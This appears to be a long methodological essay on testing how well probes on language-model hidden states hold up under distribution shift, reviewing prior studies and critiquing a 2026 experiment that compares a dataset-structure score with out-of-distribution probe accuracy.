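Ruiz and colleagues tested whether the model had lost the relevant information by training linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's wrist and the object it was handling. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average position, and negative for anything worse.

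The ID→OOD probe scored lowest of the three in 96.6 per cent of cases for the wrist and 92.9 per cent for the object. The object is the better test because the model receives the robot's position as an input. For the object, the median ID→OOD score was −1.32 on the hidden states for images and text, and −3.33 on those for actions. OOD→OOD scores recovered in most cases but generally stayed below the ID→ID scores.

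Ruiz and colleagues conclude that much of the information survives but is misaligned, meaning that the model encodes it differently in the changed scenes and the original probe can no longer decode it. In the review example, by contrast, the encoding stayed the same and the shortcut stopped working. Both cases produce a low ID→OOD score and a higher OOD→OOD score.

The negative $R^2$ values may exaggerate the misalignment. If every prediction is off by the same $\delta$ standard deviations of the target, $R^2$ falls by $\delta^2$, so a constant error of about 1.5 standard deviations lowers a probe's score from 0.9 to −1.32. A new intercept, the constant that the probe adds to its weighted sum, would correct this error without changing the probe's directions. Refitting only the intercept on shifted examples would show how much of the failure comes from a constant error. The probes also had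 no penalty on large weights, which can make predictions erratic on unfamiliar inputs.

The study used one model and one training seed, and it compared stages of fine-tuning rather than pretraining datasets. Its protocols apply directly to a dataset comparison, but its finding that most of the information survived may not hold for one.

### What fine-tuning does under shift

In earlier work on image models, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022). Fine-tuning was more accurate in distribution (85 per cent against 83) but less accurate out of distribution (59 per cent against 66).

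They explain the loss of accuracy with a linear model, $f(x) = v^{T}Bx$, in which $B$ represents the backbone and $v$ the probe. Fine-tuning changes $B$ only in directions that the training inputs cover. Because $v$ adapts to the changed features, the model makes wrong predictions on inputs whose features have stayed the same.

Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, the pretrained feature is also $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. A linear probe multiplies the feature by a learned weight $v$. It learns $v = 1$ and is right everywhere. Fine-tuning with very small steps, starting from $v = 0$, changes both $v$ and the coefficient of $x_1$ inside the feature. They end at about 0.79 and 1.27, whose product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. The coefficient of $x_2$ inside the feature is still 1, so the model predicts $x_1 + 0.79x_2$.

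Fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from it reduced the damage. Accuracy was 1 point higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in distribution and 10 points higher out of distribution. Fine-tuning could still beat linear probing under shift when the pretrained features were poorer or the two distributions were very similar.

An OOD ranking of datasets based on frozen probes may therefore not hold after fine-tuning. For example, the forum backbone could have better features for restaurant reviews but lose more of them during fine-tuning on film reviews.

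### Retraining the last layer

Kumar and colleagues trained their probes only on in-distribution labels. In the same year, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson took classifiers that had learned a shortcut and retrained only the final linear layer on data in which the shortcut no longer worked (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022).

One of their tasks, Waterbirds, is to tell waterbirds from land birds in images where the background usually matches the type of bird. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst, from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent because the classifier had stopped using a helpful shortcut, the background.

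Two of their benchmarks used text and a pretrained BERT model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where words such as "never" were the shortcut, and from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent for detecting toxic comments. The lower final scores could reflect missing features, harder tasks or noisier labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained models on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each model on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background:

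| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images suggests that the models learned very different amounts about birds from the three datasets. Removing the background almost eliminates the difference. The models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned much about birds before training on these datasets.

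Other experiments used no pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and the bottom picture determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent. A linear classifier trained on balanced data could still decode the bottom picture accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99 or 95 per cent of training images, the classifier could decode the photographs too.

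A shortcut in a dataset can be so simple and reliable that the model never learns the harder feature, but a few examples where the shortcut fails may be enough to prevent this.

### When the information really is missing

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, built a similar test and found that the training method also matters. Their images paired a digit with a photograph of a car or a plane. The digit always matched the photograph in training and was unrelated to it in the shifted data. They trained backbones in three ways: on the labels (supervised), by matching altered views of the same image (self-supervised), and by reconstructing the image (autoencoders). They then froze the backbones and trained linear probes to classify the photograph. The accuracies below follow from their published averages:

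| Backbone training | ID→ID | ID→OOD | OOD→OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

The ID→ID and ID→OOD scores are almost the same for all three methods, even though a linear probe can recover the photograph's class from the self-supervised and autoencoder backbones but not from the supervised one.

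The opposite happened when the task was to detect cancer in tissue scans from different hospitals. Probes trained on scans from the original hospitals scored about 55 per cent on the shifted scans with features from the autoencoders and 79 per cent with features from the supervised backbone. Retraining the probes on a tenth of the shifted scans brought both to about 87 per cent, so the large gap in ID→OOD scores came from the probes and not from information missing in the features.

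Shi and colleagues split the drop in accuracy under shift into two parts. Writing $A$ for accuracy, with the training and test distributions as subscripts,

$$A_{\text{ID→ID}} - A_{\text{ID→OOD}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{OOD→OOD}} - A_{\text{ID→OOD}}}_{\text{linear head bias}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{ID→ID}} - A_{\text{OOD→OOD}}}_{\text{shift sensitivity}} .$$

They attribute the linear head bias to the probe and the shift sensitivity to the backbone. In the review example, the news backbone's 45-point drop consists of 35 points of head bias and 10 of shift sensitivity, while the forum backbone has neither. But the two backbones expose equally good information about restaurant reviews. The news backbone's 10 points of shift sensitivity come only from the extra accuracy that length gave it on film reviews. The OOD→OOD scores are a better basis for comparing backbones because they don't penalize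 a backbone for that extra accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later study by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that builds on these results by retraining the last layer without balanced data, giving more weight to examples with a high loss. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all layers. A low OOD→OOD score at one layer therefore does not prove that the whole backbone lacks the information.

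### Truth probes on new datasets

Language models give similarly mixed results. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an early study, trained linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, an older model, to separate true from false statements. Combining 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers gave about 1,500 probes. The study trained each probe on 400 questions from one dataset and tested it on all the datasets.

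The measure was recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset (ID→OOD) divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset (OOD→OOD). In the middle and later layers, 36 per cent of probes had an average recovered accuracy above 80 per cent. The best probe, trained on questions about which category a text belonged to, reached 92.8 per cent.

These shares are inflated because guessing alone would achieve part of the best probe's accuracy. If the best probe on a dataset is 95 per cent accurate, a probe that recovers 80 per cent of that is 76 per cent accurate. With two equally likely answers, guessing is 50 per cent accurate, so the second probe has only 58 per cent of the best probe's advantage over guessing.

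Probes fitted with linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts for correlations between coordinates, did better in distribution than probes fitted by taking the difference between the average true and false states, but worse on other datasets. An experimenter who chooses the fitting method by held-out accuracy may therefore pick one that does worse under shift.

Probes also transferred better between datasets from the same source paper, which shared a prompt style. Some of the failures may therefore come from the question format rather than how the model represents truth.

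### Ordinary typing errors

Even a shift much smaller than a change of dataset can make a probe less accurate. David and colleagues added common typing errors to prompts, changing an average of 3.3 characters in each, and tested their last-token linear probe for detecting malicious prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the probe caught 85.4 per cent of malicious prompts, down from 97.4 per cent without the added errors.

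An MLP probe at the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe. Using more tokens helped far more: averaging over the last 16 reduced the loss to 0.9 points, and attention pooling over the whole message reduced it to 0.5. Many of the errors were near the end of the message, and their effect on the hidden states faded within about ten tokens.

Pooling was less effective when errors were spread throughout the message. With a typing error in every second word, attention pooling lost 3.8 points and the last-token linear probe lost 6.9. An MLP probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8, although it had been the most robust to errors near the end.

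David and colleagues also found a fix that keeps the single-token probe. They appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and retrained the probe to read the end of it, which cut the original 12-point loss to 0.6 points. A large gap between two backbones under a shift like this may therefore depend on the token position the experimenter chose.

Moving to new datasets lowered accuracy more than the typing errors did. When one whole dataset at a time was left out of training and used for testing, accuracy fell from over 99 per cent to between 77 and 81 per cent, depending on the probe. Results varied widely with the dataset left out, so a score from a single out-of-distribution split can be misleading.

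### When only the threshold is wrong

A two-class probe computes a score and compares it with a threshold. If the shift moves all the scores by the same amount, the probe still ranks reviews equally well, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

Suppose the probe's scores on film reviews follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. With a threshold of 0, accuracy is 84 per cent. Now suppose every score is 1 higher on restaurant reviews, so the centres are at +2 and 0. The probe classifies 98 per cent of positive reviews correctly but only half of the negative ones, and its accuracy falls to 74 per cent. Moving the threshold to 1 restores accuracy to 84 per cent without changing the probe's weights.

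The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the reviews, so it is 0.92 in both cases.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the backbone with an updated version while keeping the prompts, probe and threshold fixed. In 11 of 18 cases, the update at least doubled or halved the share of harmless prompts flagged, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

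In the case with the largest rise, the probe flagged 15.12 per cent of harmless prompts, up from 1.01 per cent. In another case the scores moved the other way, and the probe flagged fewer harmless prompts, but its detection of harmful ones fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, even though the AUC dropped only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Shire and Kim tested the repair in nine cases. In each, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This needed no new labels or changes to the probe's weights. An MLP probe failed in much the same way, and the same repair brought its false-alarm rate close to the target. The repair did not always restore detection. In the case with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6 per cent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 per cent after the reset.

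In a dataset comparison, the experimenter fits a new probe to each backbone, which avoids the mismatch that Shire and Kim created. But a change in the text can also shift the scores, perhaps more on one backbone than on the other. If the news probe's accuracy on restaurant reviews falls from 84 to 74 per cent while its AUC stays at 0.92, the first thing to try is a new threshold. Without the AUC, the experimenter might conclude that the news backbone had lost information about sentiment.

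In the shortcut example, by contrast, both the probe's weights and its threshold are wrong. If the two features err independently, the news probe's AUC falls from 0.98 on film reviews to 0.68 on restaurant reviews. The best new threshold raises its accuracy from 50 to only 67.5 per cent, whereas retraining raises it to 85.

The AUC cannot replace accuracy, because a user of the probe still needs a threshold that works. It can also stay high when the probe fails at strict thresholds. In David and colleagues' experiment, the AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the 12-point loss in detection remained after the threshold was reset for the misspelled prompts. The misspellings had lowered the scores of some malicious prompts so far that no threshold could restore both the original detection rate and the original false-alarm rate.

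A comparison under distribution shift should report accuracy at the original threshold, the AUC, and accuracy after resetting the threshold on separate shifted examples. If the reset uses labels, those labels count toward the probe budget.

### Designing the OOD split

The experimenter should change one named property of the data at a time. Restaurant reviews can differ from film reviews in topic, length, website and the share of positive labels, so a drop in accuracy would have many possible causes. A better set of tests might change only the website in one test and only the topic in another.

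Ruiz and colleagues' results show why a report of accuracy under distribution shift should say what changed. On one set of tasks, the robot succeeded 79 per cent of the time right after learning each task, 86 per cent with different lighting, and 26 per cent with a different starting position. An average over all the changes would hide this range.

Varying the strength of a shift is also informative. Shi and colleagues selected tissue scans so that the hospital was unrelated, partly related or perfectly related to the label in the training data, and tested on the same shifted images each time. An experimenter could do the same with length and sentiment by choosing which film reviews to include in the probe's training split. If the news probe's OOD accuracy falls steadily as the correlation between length and sentiment rises, the probe is probably relying on length.

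The share of positive reviews should stay the same across test splits unless it is what is being tested. A probe that correctly classifies 90 per cent of positive reviews and 70 per cent of negative ones scores 80 per cent on a balanced split. It scores 88 per cent on a split with 90 per cent positive reviews, though it is no better at recognising either class.

The labelling rule must also stay the same. If three stars counts as positive for films but negative for restaurants, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the changed definition. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, out of their main comparison partly because its categories of harm had changed. When the experimenter edits the text, someone should check that the original label still applies. In a related check, David and colleagues used a language model to compare the replies to clean and misspelled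 prompts. It classified 94.6 per cent of the pairs as responses to the same request.

The experimenter should test every backbone on the same shifted examples and choose layers and probe settings on in-distribution validation data. If these are chosen on shifted data, the results instead show how well the probe does with some labels from the new distribution. That can be reasonable if the shifted labels count toward the budget, and Shi and colleagues tuned their models this way on the hospital data.

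Finally, the shifted text should be equally rare in each pretraining dataset. "Out of distribution" is relative to the probe's training examples, so the backbone may still have been pretrained on plenty of similar text. Kumar and colleagues note that pretrained features can work under shift because the pretraining data covered both the original and the shifted inputs. If the forum dataset contains thousands of posts about restaurants and the news dataset has very few, a shift to restaurant reviews is much smaller for the forum backbone. Typing errors would also favour it, since forum messages contain more of them than edited articles.

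One check is to search both pretraining datasets for restaurant reviews and related vocabulary. Another is to measure each backbone's next-token loss on film and restaurant reviews, which requires no labels. Suppose the loss rises from 3.2 nats per token on film reviews to 3.8 on restaurant reviews for the news backbone, and from 3.1 to 3.2 for the forum backbone. The text and tokenizer are the same for both, so the larger rise suggests that restaurant reviews are less familiar to the news backbone.

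The forum dataset's restaurant text is a real advantage for someone choosing a backbone to classify restaurant reviews. But an accuracy gain that comes from this text is weak evidence that forum text makes a backbone more robust to shifts in general. To test that claim, the experimenter could remove restaurant text from both datasets before pretraining, or use several shifts, including some to domains that the news dataset covers better.

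## A worked case: two synthetic datasets

In May 2026, Hongmin Li published a dataset comparison that illustrates how much the result can depend on the labels, the test split and the number of seeds. Li tested whether a score for the total structure a model learns from a dataset must rank datasets in the same order as OOD probe accuracy. Li designed two datasets to make the rankings differ, and the rankings differed in two of three seeds.

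### Epiplexity and transfer

The idea behind the score is epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues proposed as a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Let $X$ be a dataset, and consider all programs that can assign it a probability within a time limit $T$. Let $P^\star$ be the program that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

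where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The two parts of this minimum have separate names:

$$S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^\star(X)}\right].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the structure in the best program. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable. Random noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely predicts it as well as any other program. A simple repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

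Nobody can search through all such programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network. If $P_i$ is the network after $i$ training steps, $Z_i$ is the data it sees next and $M$ is the number of steps, their simpler estimate is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

This measure is the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. It is small if the loss never falls or falls at once, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length is a similar area, but it measures how hard one task is to learn, so a smaller value is better.

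Finzi and colleagues argue that data with high epiplexity leaves more structure in the model that it may be able to reuse on unfamiliar tasks. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games with the final board written either before or after the moves. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both groups of models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first models were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

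*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) calls the link between epiplexity and out-of-distribution performance "largely untested" and tests it on five domains of the Pile, a large text collection. With one model trained on each domain, the correlation between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks was 0.88. Because there are only five points, a 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about 0 to 0.99.

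Li tests the stronger claim that, for a fixed model, probe and task, a dataset with a higher structure score never gives lower OOD probe accuracy. One counterexample is enough to refute this claim. The study is a warning against overusing these scores. It doesn't refute the position of Finzi and colleagues, because they explicitly deny any such guarantee.

### The sequences

Every sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 80. The first 58 are background, and the last six are

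$$\text{marker},\; u_1,\; \text{marker},\; u_2,\; \text{query},\; \text{answer}.$$

Sixteen of the tokens are split between two groups, which Li calls buckets. In an informative example, $u_1$ and $u_2$ come from these sixteen, and the answer indicates whether they are from the same bucket. In an uninformative example, $u_1$ and $u_2$ can be any content tokens, and the answer is independent of them. Predicting the answer has the same form as deciding whether a review's verdicts on acting and script match.

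The background follows nested templates. An opening token precedes a chunk of tokens, a middle token separates it from a second chunk that may repeat the first, and a closing token ends the pattern. Filler tokens appear in between. Five settings distinguish the datasets:

| Setting | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Background strength: how often filler follows a pattern | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Repeat probability: how often the second chunk copies the first | 0.95 | 0.35 |
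| Maximum nesting depth | 5 | 2 |
| Relevance prevalence: share of informative examples | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Relevance noise: how often $u_2$ comes from the wrong bucket | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Dataset A has a rich, predictable background and few examples of the rule. Dataset B has a simpler and more random background, and almost every sequence illustrates the rule. The OOD split changes which tokens appear in the background and how they repeat, but not the rule.

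### The backbone, the probe and the proxy

The backbone is a four-layer language model with 128-dimensional hidden states and four attention heads. Li trained three copies on each dataset, each with a different seed, using 50,000 sequences, 12 epochs and a learning rate of 0.0003. The validation, held-out and OOD splits have 5,000 sequences each.

The MLP probe reads the hidden state at the query token, just before the answer. With 256 hidden units and two classes, it has

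$$256 \times 129 + 2 \times 257 = 33{,}538$$

parameters. It trains for 100 epochs in batches of 1,024, at a learning rate of 0.001. Its training examples are the 50,000 pretraining sequences of the same dataset, with their answers as labels.

The structure score, or proxy, is

$$\mathcal{S} = -\min_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{(t)} - 10^{-6}\log N,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{(t)}$ is the validation loss at time $t$ and $N$ is the backbone's number of parameters. Since $N$ is the same for both datasets, the last term cancels. The proxy ranks datasets by their lowest validation loss, each measured on its own sequences.

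The table gives the results for each seed. The proxy gap is A minus B, and the accuracy gaps are B minus A, so a seed shows the reversal when the first two gaps are both positive. The filtered check repeats the probing using only informative examples.

| Seed | Proxy gap | OOD accuracy gap | OOD accuracy gap, filtered check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.241 | −0.006 | 0.015 |
| 123 | 1.239 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
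| 456 | 1.217 | 0.474 | 0.484 |
| Mean | 1.232 | 0.239 | 0.256 |

The proxy ranks dataset A higher by nearly the same margin in all three seeds. The probe does much better on backbone B in two seeds and about equally well on both backbones in the third. Li reports only the gaps in accuracy, not the accuracies themselves, which makes it harder to tell what happened in each run.

### Validation loss is not epiplexity

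The proxy is almost insensitive to the task by design, because the answer is only one of the 63 tokens the model predicts in each sequence. Learning the rule perfectly can reduce the loss on that token by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or 0.011 nats when averaged over the sequence. That is less than 1 per cent of the proxy gap, so the background determines the ranking.

A low validation loss also does not imply high epiplexity. A dataset that repeats one token forever would get the best possible proxy score, although there is almost nothing to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues distinguish the final loss, which reflects the time-bounded entropy, from epiplexity, which is the structure a model had to learn to reach that loss.

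Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, measured both quantities for 26 programs that generate synthetic training data. Their networks had 0.69 million parameters, about the size of Li's. They estimated epiplexity from a single pass over 40,000 fresh sequences per program. Separately, they pretrained networks on each program's data, fine-tuned them on encyclopedia articles and measured perplexity, a form of prediction loss for which lower is better. The table gives averages for four kinds of program:

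| Program | Final loss on its own data | Estimated epiplexity | Perplexity on articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published generators | 0.859 | 843 | 5.69 |
| Written by hand | 0.986 | 1,115 | 5.47 |
| Written by a language model, before any search | 0.981 | 1,427 | 5.46 |
| Improved by an automated search | 0.943 | 1,505 | 5.28 |

Li's proxy would rank the published generators first because their data has the lowest loss, but they have the least epiplexity and gave the worst perplexity. Over all 26 programs, the rank correlation with perplexity was −0.64 for epiplexity and −0.08 for final loss.

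Epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one, even though the final programs gave slightly lower perplexity on average.

Li assumes only that the proxy rises as the learner extracts more regularity, not that it equals epiplexity. The experiment therefore gives a counterexample for validation loss. Dataset A may have more or less epiplexity than dataset B. Its background has deeper nesting to learn, but it is also more repetitive, so a network may learn it quickly. The training-loss curves could help settle this, but only roughly, because the estimate assumes that the model has not seen the data before, and here it made 12 passes over the same sequences. Su and colleagues left the smaller Pile domains out of their test because of the same assumption.

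### Unequal accuracy ceilings

Nobody can predict a random answer better than chance. If the answers to uninformative examples are evenly split, then with prevalence $\rho$ and noise $\eta$ the accuracy ceiling is

$$\rho(1-\eta) + \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

This is $0.092 + 0.45 = 0.542$ with dataset A's settings and $0.9405 + 0.025 = 0.966$ with dataset B's. How this affects the result depends on the prevalence in the OOD splits, which the paper does not specify.

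Suppose each OOD split keeps the prevalence and noise of its own dataset. A probe that had learned the rule perfectly would score 0.54 on A and 0.97 on B, a gap of 0.42 unrelated to the hidden states. Accuracy on A must lie between 0.46, for a probe that always contradicts the rule, and 0.54. In seed 42, the probe on backbone B scored about the same as the one on A, so it cannot have scored much above 0.54, although 0.97 was possible. It had learned almost nothing that worked on the shifted sequences. Given the reported gap in seed 456, the probe on B must have scored close to its maximum and the one on A close to chance.

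Suppose both OOD splits have the same prevalence and noise, so their ceilings are equal and the gaps reflect a real difference between the probes. If the probe on A does no worse than chance, the largest possible gap is $\rho(0.5-\eta)$. Even with some allowance for test noise, a gap of 0.474 requires a shared prevalence of at least about 0.92. Both probes would then be tested on data much like dataset B, and the probe on A would have failed that test in seed 456.

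Even then, the probes would have learned from very different labels. Both probes get 50,000 labels, but about 45,000 of dataset A's are random. Allowing for the noise in the rest, dataset A's labels carry at most about 3,000 bits about the rule, and dataset B's about 43,700. This difference counts against Li's argument that the fixed probe budget makes the comparison depend on what the hidden states expose and not on the labelled data. Using one common pool of labelled examples for both probes would have avoided both this problem and the unequal ceilings.

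### The filtered check

The filtered check removes the uninformative examples from the training, held-out and OOD splits and fits new probes. With each dataset's own noise, the ceilings become 0.92 for A and 0.99 for B, a difference that can explain a gap of only 0.07. The gaps in seeds 123 and 456 are far larger.

The gap of 0.015 in seed 42 is too small to count as evidence. It is smaller than the difference between the ceilings, and if dataset A's OOD split keeps its own prevalence, only about 500 informative sequences remain for testing, which gives a standard error of 0.022 at chance accuracy. Li counts all three seeds as support for the proposed mechanism, but only two clearly support it.

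The check equalises label quality much better than the main comparison does, but its filter gives the probe on backbone B almost ten times the training budget of the probe on A. The probe on A now trains on about 5,000 labels and the one on B on about 47,500. Both train for 100 epochs in batches of 1,024, so the probe on A makes about 500 updates and the one on B about 4,700.

The sixteen tokens form 256 ordered pairs, so 5,000 examples include each pair about 20 times. With access to $u_1$ and $u_2$, a lookup table would be enough to learn nearly all the answers, despite the 8 per cent noise. Yet the gap of 0.484 in seed 456 means the probe on A scored at most 0.52. Either backbone A does not expose the two tokens in a form that this probe can extract with this budget, or 500 updates were too few, or the probe relied on background features that changed in the OOD split. Held-out accuracy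 would help distinguish the last explanation from the others, but the paper does not report it.

The backbone has already trained twelve times on each sequence used for the probe, including the answer. It may have memorised the random answers, which can mislead the probe. Dataset A has far more random answers, so any such effect would mainly hurt the probe on backbone A.

The comparison also lacks an untrained baseline. A network with random weights might keep $u_1$ and $u_2$ recoverable, and an MLP probe could then learn the rule by itself. If such a network scored well, the low accuracy on A would suggest that pretraining on A had made the tokens harder to extract, not that pretraining on B had made them easier. Without a linear probe, we also can't tell whether backbone B or the probe compares the buckets. It is plausible that the backbone does, since the answer is the next token and the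 model's output layer is linear.

### The ablations

Li also ran two ablations, versions of the experiment in which the datasets differ in only one respect. In the background-only version, both have a relevance prevalence of 0.60 and a noise of 0.03. In the relevance-only version, both have a background strength of 0.60, a repeat probability of 0.65 and a maximum depth of 3. Each used three seeds, and the table gives the means:

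| What differs between A and B | Proxy gap | OOD accuracy gap | OOD accuracy gap, filtered check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and relevance | 1.232 | 0.239 | 0.256 |
| Background only | 1.268 | 0.006 | −0.003 |
| Relevance only | −0.039 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The proxy gap clearly comes from the background, because it remains when the datasets have the same relevance settings and disappears when they have the same background. The rule can account for at most about 0.01 of the small negative value in the last row. Most of that value probably arises because $u_1$ and $u_2$ are easier to guess when they usually come from sixteen tokens.

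Li interprets the collapse of the OOD gap in the background-only version as evidence that task-relevant structure drives OOD accuracy. But the gap also falls from 0.239 to 0.016 in the relevance-only version, whose datasets have exactly the same prevalence and noise as in the main experiment. If relevance were sufficient, most of the gap should have remained. Li discusses this version mainly as a failure to reproduce the proxy gap and does not explain why the accuracy gap nearly vanishes too. Together, the ablations indicate that the accuracy gap requires both the relevance and background differences.

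In the relevance-only result, the ceilings are still 0.54 and 0.97 if the OOD splits keep their own prevalence, but the probe on backbone B must have averaged no more than about 0.56. Unequal ceilings therefore make a large gap possible, but the gap appears only if backbone B learns something useful for the task.

A backbone may learn the rule within 12 epochs only if the rule appears in almost every sequence and the background leaves little else to learn, which would fit all three rows. Only dataset B in the main experiment meets both conditions. Alternatively, a simple background may change less under the shift, so a probe trained on it would transfer better. Li's experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

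Chance is a third possibility. If each run in the relevance-only version still had a two-in-three chance of a large gap, as in the main experiment, all three runs would lack one about once in 27 attempts. That is unlikely, but there are too few seeds to rule it out.

### Three seeds and an existence claim

The three OOD gaps in the main experiment have a mean of 0.239 and a standard deviation of 0.240. Treating each seed's gap as one observation gives a 95 per cent interval of

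$$0.239 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.240}{\sqrt{3}},$$

or from about −0.36 to 0.84. The experiment therefore does not establish that dataset B would give higher OOD accuracy on average over many seeds. Li reports no interval and describes the evidence as directional.

The interval assumes roughly normal variation, which may be wrong here. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tasks on which training runs with different seeds divide into successes and failures. The mean summarizes such runs poorly because few of them are close to it. Seed 42 looks like a failure and seed 456 looks like a success, while the run with seed 123 may have learned only part of the rule. For a task like this, the share of runs that learn the rule is more informative than the average gap.

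A single reversal is still enough to show that the backbone with the better proxy score can have lower OOD accuracy, which is all Li claims. This happened in two pairs of trained backbones, with accuracy gaps of 0.249 and 0.474. With 5,000 test sequences per backbone, the standard error of a gap within one seed is at most 0.01, so the choice of test sequences cannot explain either gap.

The existence claim also holds with unequal ceilings, but it becomes less interesting. If the OOD splits keep their own prevalence, one could produce a reversal in the accuracy rankings by adding random labels to dataset A, even if the two backbones exposed the rule equally well.

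A mathematical example avoids these problems. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied an approximation to epiplexity that scores a representation by how its variance is spread across directions. They proved that two representations can have identical scores even though a linear classifier is perfect on one and no better than chance on the other. The proof needs no training runs, but it compares representations directly and does not show how often real datasets would produce such a pair.

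### A redesigned protocol

A better experiment could keep Li's sequences, backbone and question. Since a program generates the data, the labels need no manual annotation and no sequence has to repeat.

1. **Cross the two differences.** Generate four datasets that combine A's or B's background with A's or B's relevance settings. The ablations used intermediate values, so they never tested A's background with B's relevance, or the reverse.
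2. **Pretrain on fresh sequences.** Use 600,000 different sequences per dataset instead of 12 passes over 50,000. The number of updates stays the same, and the backbone cannot benefit from memorising random answers.
3. **Train ten seeds per dataset**, and keep the initial weights of each run as its untrained baseline. If the standard deviation stays at 0.24, a 95 per cent interval for the mean gap will extend about 0.17 to either side. The cost is modest: Gu and colleagues pretrained a network of similar size for 60,000 steps in 0.14 GPU-hours.
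4. **Record two proxies**: the final validation loss, and the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. A single pass over the data makes the area a usable estimate of epiplexity.
5. **Build one labelled pool for all backbones.** Every example should be informative, with no noise and balanced answers, so that the ceiling is 1. The background can use the intermediate settings from the relevance-only ablation. A second version of the pool has the shifted background.
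6. **Reserve 64 of the 256 token pairs for testing.** Each token should still appear in other pairs during training. A probe then cannot succeed by memorising the answer to every pair. As a control task, assign a random answer to each training pair and test on new sequences with the same pairs.
7. **Fit a linear probe and the 256-unit MLP probe** on standardised hidden states, with 250, 500, 1,000 and so on up to 16,000 labels. Both backbones get the same examples, the same number of updates and the same tuning on validation data. Name one combination in advance as the main result, for instance the MLP with 4,000 labels.
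8. **Test within each background and across the shift**, using the ID→ID, ID→OOD and OOD→OOD protocols. Also record how often the backbone itself gives the correct answer token the higher probability, which requires no probe.
9. **Publish the accuracy of every run**, together with the mean gap, its interval and the share of runs that learned the rule.

The claim that dataset B led the model to expose more information about the rule would have good support if three things happened. Backbone B would have to lead in the OOD→OOD test, with an interval that excludes zero. It would have to beat its own untrained baseline. And its lead on the real task would have to be much larger than any lead on the control task. Other outcomes would support different conclusions:

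| Outcome on the common pool | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| B leads with the linear probe but not with the MLP | Both backbones expose the tokens or their buckets, but only B makes the answer easy to extract |
| B leads in ID→OOD but not in OOD→OOD | Both expose the information, but the probe on A relied on background features |
| B leads, but only matches its untrained baseline | Training on A made the information harder to extract; training on B added none |
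| B leads with few labels, and A catches up | The information is easier to learn from B, but A exposes it too |
| Narrow intervals around zero for every probe and label count | The original gap came from unequal labels, ceilings or probe training |

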